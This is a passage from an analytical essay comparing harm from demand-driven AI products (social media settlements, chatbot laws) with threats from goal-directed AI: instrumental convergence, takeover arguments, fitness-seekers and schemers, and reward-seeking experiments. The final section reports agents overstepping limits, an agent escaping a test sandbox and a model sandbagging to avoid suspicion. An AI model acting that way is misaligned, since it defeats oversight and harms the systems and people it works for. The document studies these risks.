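The largest case ended on 26 August, when Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories up to $17 billion over ten years. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), Instagram and Facebook must limit under-18s to two hours a day and block them from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts from these users and pay for an independent auditor. The court has since entered the judgment, so the deadlines are running, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram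 after two hours a day*.

Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another, so a company that acted alone would lose users to its rivals. Under the settlement, Meta will therefore pay $5 billion of the total only if its main rivals accept similar terms. If they do, Meta's own daily limit for teenagers will drop to one hour. In September, TikTok agreed to a two-hour limit and a night-time block for teenagers in Alabama, and to pay the state at least $100 million (Huamani, 2026, *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million*).

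In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) considers TikTok's commitments weak compared with Meta's. She also objects that a company is paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors, and that the public has no real chance to challenge the deals. She argues that the constitutional protection of free speech would prevent legislatures from passing some of these rules.

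The settlement barely changes the engagement-based feed, the main product of selection by demand. Teenagers will still get that feed unless they choose another one, and Meta has to remind them of the choice only four times a year. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Landmark Meta Settlement Targets Harmful Product Design* cites internal Meta data showing that fewer than 2% of young users adopted some optional safety tools. The time limits also expire after five years, or up to ten if the rivals join. Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026) suggests that the financial penalty is modest too.

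Courts also have weaker evidence of harm from social media than they had against tobacco. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts reject the idea of addiction that the verdicts rest on. The experiments with limit-setting tools show that people use social media more than they want to, but no test can measure how much of a teenager's depression came from an app. Companies can dispute the cause in every new case, and thousands are still pending.

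European regulators have moved slowly as well. The European Commission opened its investigation of TikTok in February 2024. Two years later it preliminarily found that features such as infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). The maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if TikTok's parent company reached its reported sales target for 2025. The Commission made a similar finding against Instagram and Facebook in July 2026, and in November it found that TikTok's "For You" feed could draw users into harmful "rabbit holes".

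These findings are all preliminary, and TikTok rejects those against it. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis of the Meta finding contestable. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, Dittmer (2026) blames the delay on a law that requires regulators to prove a violation but doesn't first set clear standards. She wants binding design rules and a requirement that companies prove their products are safe.

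### Rules for chatbots

Regulation of chatbots has come sooner. In November 2025, Character.AI, a companion-chatbot company that bereaved parents had sued, stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters. California's first companion-chatbot law, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users.

California went further in September with a law named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. It sets time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. A separate law requires social media companies to either remove features such as infinite scroll for under-16s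 or keep those users off their platforms. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that this second law defines "addictive" so broadly that it amounts to a ban on social media for that age group.

New York's law targets traits that customers reward. It bars companion chatbots from flattering under-18s, claiming to have emotions or encouraging secrecy. The governor signed it on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state can sue violators and have a chatbot shut down. However, a policy analyst quoted in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) doubts that the law clearly distinguishes banned behaviour from ordinary responsiveness. Researchers have also had difficulty separating flattery from warmth.

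The European Union's AI Act has a broader ban, which has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove that a company wanted the harm. It is less clear whether the ban covers flattery that a model learned from users' ratings, since nobody chose it as a technique.

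China's internet regulator proposed rules for human-like AI in December 2025. They would prohibit emotional manipulation and require companies to step in when users become dependent and to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. They would cover adults as well as children. Most of the American measures protect only minors, although the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 also accuse it of deceiving adults. A catastrophic loss of human control would depend mainly on the judgment of adults, who vote, manage companies and run governments.

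### When a harm would outrun correction

Correction comes too late if a harm becomes irreversible before people notice it, agree to act and remove the product. In the United States, strong evidence that leaded petrol was contaminating the general public took about 40 years to emerge. Restricting the petrol took another decade, and removing it took two more. Removal can be much faster for AI. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But a company can restore a feature just as quickly, and it can't withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released.

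Harm from AI products may take longer to notice. Scientists could measure the traces lead left without asking anyone how they felt, but a gradual loss of judgment leaves no such traces. Researchers also need earlier measurements to compare with, as the British scientists in Antarctica had. If most students and office workers come to rely on AI before anyone has tested how well they reason without it, later researchers may not be able to tell what has changed. Those researchers may also be using AI assistants that have the same fault they are looking for.

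AI could also make it harder for people to agree that a product is harmful. Tobacco companies spent decades paying for research and advertising that cast doubt on the evidence that smoking is harmful. Assistants that tell each user what they want to hear could create similar doubt without any company planning it.

AI companies already face organised opposition, and Jedlička expects resistance to grow as AI threatens more people's work. More than 170,000 people supported Amnesty International's petition for a safer TikTok, according to Dittmer, and attorneys general from both American parties joined the case against Meta. A few companies run the most popular chatbots, so regulators know whom to sue. These companies also keep records of conversations. If outsiders can get access to those records, they could discover harm far sooner than anyone discovered the effects of lead.

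No current case meets the condition for harm to outrun correction. The response to social media has been very slow. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, and American teenagers are only now getting mandatory time limits. But the harms of social media have not taken away the power of courts and legislatures to restrict it. New York's ban on chatbots flattering minors will take effect just over four years after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

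Reliance on AI at work comes closest to being a harm that can't be corrected in time because, as in Arthur's model of lock-in, people could be stuck with it even after they regretted it. Correction would come too late if a whole country could no longer do essential work without AI and had nobody left to teach the missing skills. No country has reached that point, and the new chatbot laws in New York and California would do nothing to prevent it.

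## Comparison with threats from AI that has goals

Cigarettes and leaded petrol had companies to defend them, but neither product could plan its own defence. Goal-directed AI could.

### Why many goals lead to the same plans

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it, even by killing them, because nothing in its goal counts against murder. It could also play better with more computing power and paid tutors, which gives it a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Unlike the chess programs that Boudry cites, Omohundro's robot understands plugs, people and money as well as chess.

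*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) states the argument as two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about counting grains of sand. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One such aim is survival. Another is keeping one's final goals unchanged, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it still has that goal later.

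Bostrom's argument about survival applies to goals that extend into the future. An assistant that cared only about its current answer would have little reason to keep itself running after finishing that answer. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to test Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, on agents with randomly chosen desires. He found that such agents tend to preserve their desires and leave less to chance, but his results support only some of the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

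Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the path to catastrophe into six conditions:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy, and that makes plans and understands how power would help it carry them out.
2. There are strong incentives to build and use such AI.
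3. It is much harder to build versions that would never seek power in unintended ways than versions that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the versions in use do seek power, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each condition given the ones before it, and put the chance of all six holding by 2070 at about 5%. In May 2022 he raised this to more than 10%.

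Customers also supply many of the incentives in this argument's second condition, and the third condition assumes that a dangerous product can look attractive. The argument differs from the claim about demand at the fourth condition, where the product starts to act on objectives that nobody asked for.

Like Hendrycks, Carlsmith stresses that an AI with goals of its own would resist correction, which a melted-down reactor does not. A flattering chatbot doesn't resist correction either, but the people around it may, as the campaign to keep GPT-4o showed. In the demand scenario, the ones resisting are customers, companies and investors, whom other people can persuade, sue or outvote. An AI more capable than the people opposing it would be much harder to stop.

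### Five differences

| | Selection by demand | AI with goals of its own |
|---|---|---|
| What drives the harm | Customers' choices and firms' pursuit of revenue | The system's own plans |
| Customers' wishes | The product follows them, at least in the short term | The system defies them, perhaps after following them to gain trust |
| Early signs | Gradual changes across many users, such as worse judgment or lost skills | Cheating, break-ins or resistance to shutdown, unless the system hides them |
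| Effect of making every system intent-aligned | Prevents some of the harm | Prevents most of the harm |
| Suitable remedies | Long-term studies of users, product standards, preserving human skills | Better training, tests for hidden aims, monitoring, limits on what systems can access |

Intent alignment only partly addresses harm from demand, because people want different things at different times. A user may want praise tonight and good judgment next year. An assistant that helped the user develop good judgment could lose that user to one that offered praise. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, the researcher Wei Dai suggested that AI-driven persuasion might leave everyone effectively insane. Christiano considered this a separate problem from intent alignment, though he thought intent-aligned AI might help people deal with it. Wei Dai replied that it looked like an extreme case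 of "getting what you measure", the subject of the essay's first part.

Early warning signs are hard to recognise in both cases, but for different reasons. An AI with goals might behave well whenever it suspected it was being tested. A product that flatters its users but has no goals has no such reason to behave differently in a test, so a well-designed test can find the flattery, but users may see nothing wrong with it.

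A remedy for the threat from customer demand could worsen the threat from AI that has goals. Delayed ratings, like those in Liang and colleagues' experiment, discourage pleasant falsehoods. But training on distant results could teach a system to have goals about the future, and Bostrom's argument that AI systems would try to preserve themselves starts from goals of that kind.

### How selection could produce goals

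The two threats would merge if selection for useful or pleasing behaviour eventually produced AI with goals of its own. Christiano argues in Part II of *What failure looks like* that this is plausible. Machine learning tries out huge numbers of candidate models and keeps those that score well. Once the candidates understand the world well enough, one that seeks influence will also score well, because scoring well is an effective way to gain influence.

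Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It might be common because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, whereas the goal that developers intend is a much narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn roughly the right goal before it is capable enough to benefit from seeking influence. Once influence-seeking took hold, it would be hard to remove, because giving more responsibility to systems that seem nice would make seeming nice the best strategy for gaining influence. Christiano added that selection outside a computer could produce the same result, for example if engineers kept adjusting an automated company until it did better.

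*The Road to Wanting*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains why selection for results might favour systems that behave as if they want things. It gives the example of a wasp that leaves a dead cricket at the entrance to its burrow while it checks inside. When the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away during the check, the wasp dragged it back and checked the burrow again. Fabre reported repeating this forty times. A wasp from another colony of the same species took the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Evolution has often rewarded the kind of flexibility that let the second wasp overcome this obstacle, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI training to do the same.

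Business demand for capable AI workers is more likely to produce goal-directed AI than consumer demand for pleasant company. A companion app meets few obstacles when it compliments a user, so a simple habit is enough. An agent that runs a month-long project for a company will meet many obstacles, and the company will pay more for one that finds ways around them. Even a goal-directed agent, however, might pursue only the goals its owner sets.

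Goal-directedness could spread even if customers don't like it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation to track traits as a system learns. In a toy experiment that rewarded only the quality of an action, a second trait became more common when it tended to accompany good quality and rarer when it tended to accompany poor quality. If agents that work out how to win approval also finish more jobs, customers who pay for finished jobs could spread that way of thinking without knowing it exists.

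### AI that seeks to be selected

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research offers a way to analyse habits and goals together. The central idea is that a pattern in an AI's thinking gains influence if it leads to behaviour that gets the pattern selected. Mallen distinguishes three types of AI that could all do very well under selection.

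The claim that customer demand can cause a catastrophe requires only that AIs be "kludges", meaning collections of habits that each work in particular situations. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) gives the example of saying sycophantic things to users. A "fitness-seeker", by contrast, aims at being selected, or at something close to it, such as a high reward in training. A "schemer" has some other long-term goal and tries to be selected because that would give it power. All three may write the same code and please the same users during training, then behave very differently once they have more freedom.

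Varied training makes fitness-seeking more likely. If an AI trains on 1,000 kinds of task in equal amounts, a shortcut that works for one kind earns rewards in only a thousandth of the training. A general strategy of working out what the automated grader scores highly can earn rewards throughout. In the toy model of *Physics of RL* (2026), enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it is very rare at the start. Each tenfold drop in its starting frequency requires roughly the same proportional increase in variety. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a more general framework for measuring which pressures make a trait more common in training. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward.

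Demand adds to this pressure indirectly, because customers want assistants that can do many kinds of work and firms train models to do it. But Mallen notes that a firm may use only a few types of reward, so a few habits could be enough. Current models also keep much of the behaviour they learned from human writing, partly because they never try some of the tricks that would earn more reward.

### Models that side with their grader

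An AI that gets reward by cheating isn't necessarily seeking reward. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the well-known example of an AI-controlled boat in a racing game that learned to score points by going in circles. It had no concept of reward. A reward-seeker, by contrast, thinks about what would earn a high score and acts accordingly, so it may behave well if it expects the grader to catch cheating.

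*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. The versions were saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

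| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so late in training o3 responded much more to what it believed the grader rewarded, even against the wishes of OpenAI's leaders. The same tendency increased on average across 14 coding tests in which the grader and the users or developers supposedly preferred different styles of code. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and developers.

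This is better evidence of a goal than the training experiments with flattering chatbots, because o3's behaviour changed with its beliefs about what would be rewarded. By the late stage it was acting on an aim its developers had not intended. However, OpenAI never sold these versions, and automated graders, not customers, did the selecting. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model might reason about graders when it works as an agent but rely on simple habits to please users in ordinary chat.

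The result may not apply to every model. vigji (2026) tried to replicate it in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* using Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. Evidence is also mixed on whether models that learn to cheat become broadly malicious. An earlier study at Anthropic found that cheating led to sabotage and cooperation with malicious people, but *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) describes models that learned to cheat and did not become broadly malicious.

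Christiano has become more worried about this route to catastrophe. In 2019 he thought people would most likely solve intent alignment well enough to avoid disaster. In November 2026 he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported. He was concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that the models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

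### Why fitness-seekers could still be dangerous

In some ways fitness-seekers are less dangerous than schemers. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) explains that many of them would want only something easy to provide, such as a high score on the current task. Two copies might not cooperate, because each cares about its own score. They also tend to reveal their cheating, since a system that cares only about its immediate reward has little reason to hide it from people who investigate later.

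The same essay describes four ways fitness-seekers could still help to disempower humanity. They might produce safety research that looks good but is wrong. Their aims might become more ambitious during use, and the new aims could spread between copies through shared memory. Other people or AI systems might bribe them. A powerful enough fitness-seeker might also take control by force because that was the most reliable way to secure its reward.

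The first of these routes closely resembles selection by demand. A consulting report that only looks thorough can win customers whether it was written by a reward-seeking AI or by one that has habits but no goals, and buyers who can't check the report face the same problem either way. But if buyers improved their checks, a reward-seeking AI could invent new ways to look thorough.

Competition could also lead developers to replace an AI that has a visible flaw with one that has a hidden flaw. Developers might test an AI in a sealed environment by offering it a high reward for harmful behaviour and truthfully telling it that the offer is real. An AI that cares only about reward should accept, but one that wants to stay in use should refuse, because accepting could lead developers to replace it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) warns that if developers keep training until no AI accepts,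 they may be left with one that wants to stay in use. Their other choices, releasing the visibly flawed AI or falling behind their rivals, are also bad. Customers who avoid products that misbehave openly would add to the pressure to keep training, even though they were only asking for safer AI.

### Whether the catastrophe needs armed force

Carl Shulman's comments on *What failure looks like* raise the most difficult objection to the idea that AI without goals could cause a catastrophe. Shulman complained that the essay led readers to imagine a world without robot armies. Vox, for example, had described the essay's first part as a story about human irrelevance rather than extinction. Shulman argued that by the time the essay describes, every army worth having would consist of robots, and AI would end up controlling enough force to take everything from humanity.

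Christiano admitted that he had not made the end of the story clear, but he didn't regard robot armies as a short-term concern in Part I, where the only problem is specifying what AI should do. He thought developers could probably train AI to produce results that look acceptable to people on video, which would rule out obvious killing. In his view, the danger of AI killing everyone comes from goals that emerge by accident in training. He also agreed that the slow decline in Part I might be brief, with a robot takeover perhaps a year or so later.

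If Shulman is right, many scenarios that start without any AI that has goals still end with one that does. Whether they must end that way depends on the kind of catastrophe.

Human extinction is the hardest outcome to explain without AI that has goals, because something would have to keep killing people when every survivor wanted it to stop. For the same reason, the production web scenario depends on AI that no longer responds to its owners. A seizure of power also requires someone to seize it. If a general does so with an obedient robot army, the claim about customer demand doesn't cover the case.

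Mass death might happen without anyone taking control. Customers could come to rely on a few automated systems for food, electricity and medicine, and those systems could fail together during a war or a cyberattack. Christiano describes such a cascade of failures in Part II and says its immediate effects might look much like any other complex system breaking down. He thinks the important difference is that powerful influence-seeking systems would remain afterwards. If no such systems existed, survivors would have a better chance of rebuilding, but the deaths alone would meet the definition of a catastrophe.

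Dependence and lost judgment don't require force either, but they would have to last to be catastrophic, and Shulman doubts that they would. He argues that people with reasonably well-aligned AI will use it to build better AI and reverse harms such as those from Facebook's pursuit of clicks. If they have lost the power to do that, he expects them to soon lose nearly all control over the future. He therefore considers anything in between unstable.

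His argument assumes that people with good AI would want to reverse the harm and could agree to do it. AI might help people leave a collective trap together, like the one that keeps students on TikTok. It would do less for people who no longer saw a problem, because they wouldn't ask for help. But without force, a loss would be permanent only if no sizeable group anywhere kept both the skills and the desire to recover. The national differences that Jedlička describes make that unlikely in the near future.

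### Incidents that demand does not explain

Some models have already done things that their operators did not want and customers did not ask for. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) describes agents that used access keys they should not have used, deleted files or crossed security boundaries to complete difficult tasks. Customers want difficult tasks done, which can explain why firms build persistent agents but not why those agents ignored limits set by the people they were working for. Training that rewarded apparent success is a more direct explanation.

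In July 2026, an agent running on several OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent exploited an unknown software flaw and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which later reconstructed about 17,600 of its actions. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual restrictions to measure their hacking skills, so the agent was doing the kind of work it had been given. The incident is better evidence that the agent pursued its task recklessly than that it had a plan of its own, but customers' preferences played no direct part.

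A case from Anthropic's own tests is even harder to attribute to demand, because customers don't benefit when an AI makes its answer worse to avoid getting caught. According to Højmark and colleagues, the company reported that a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.
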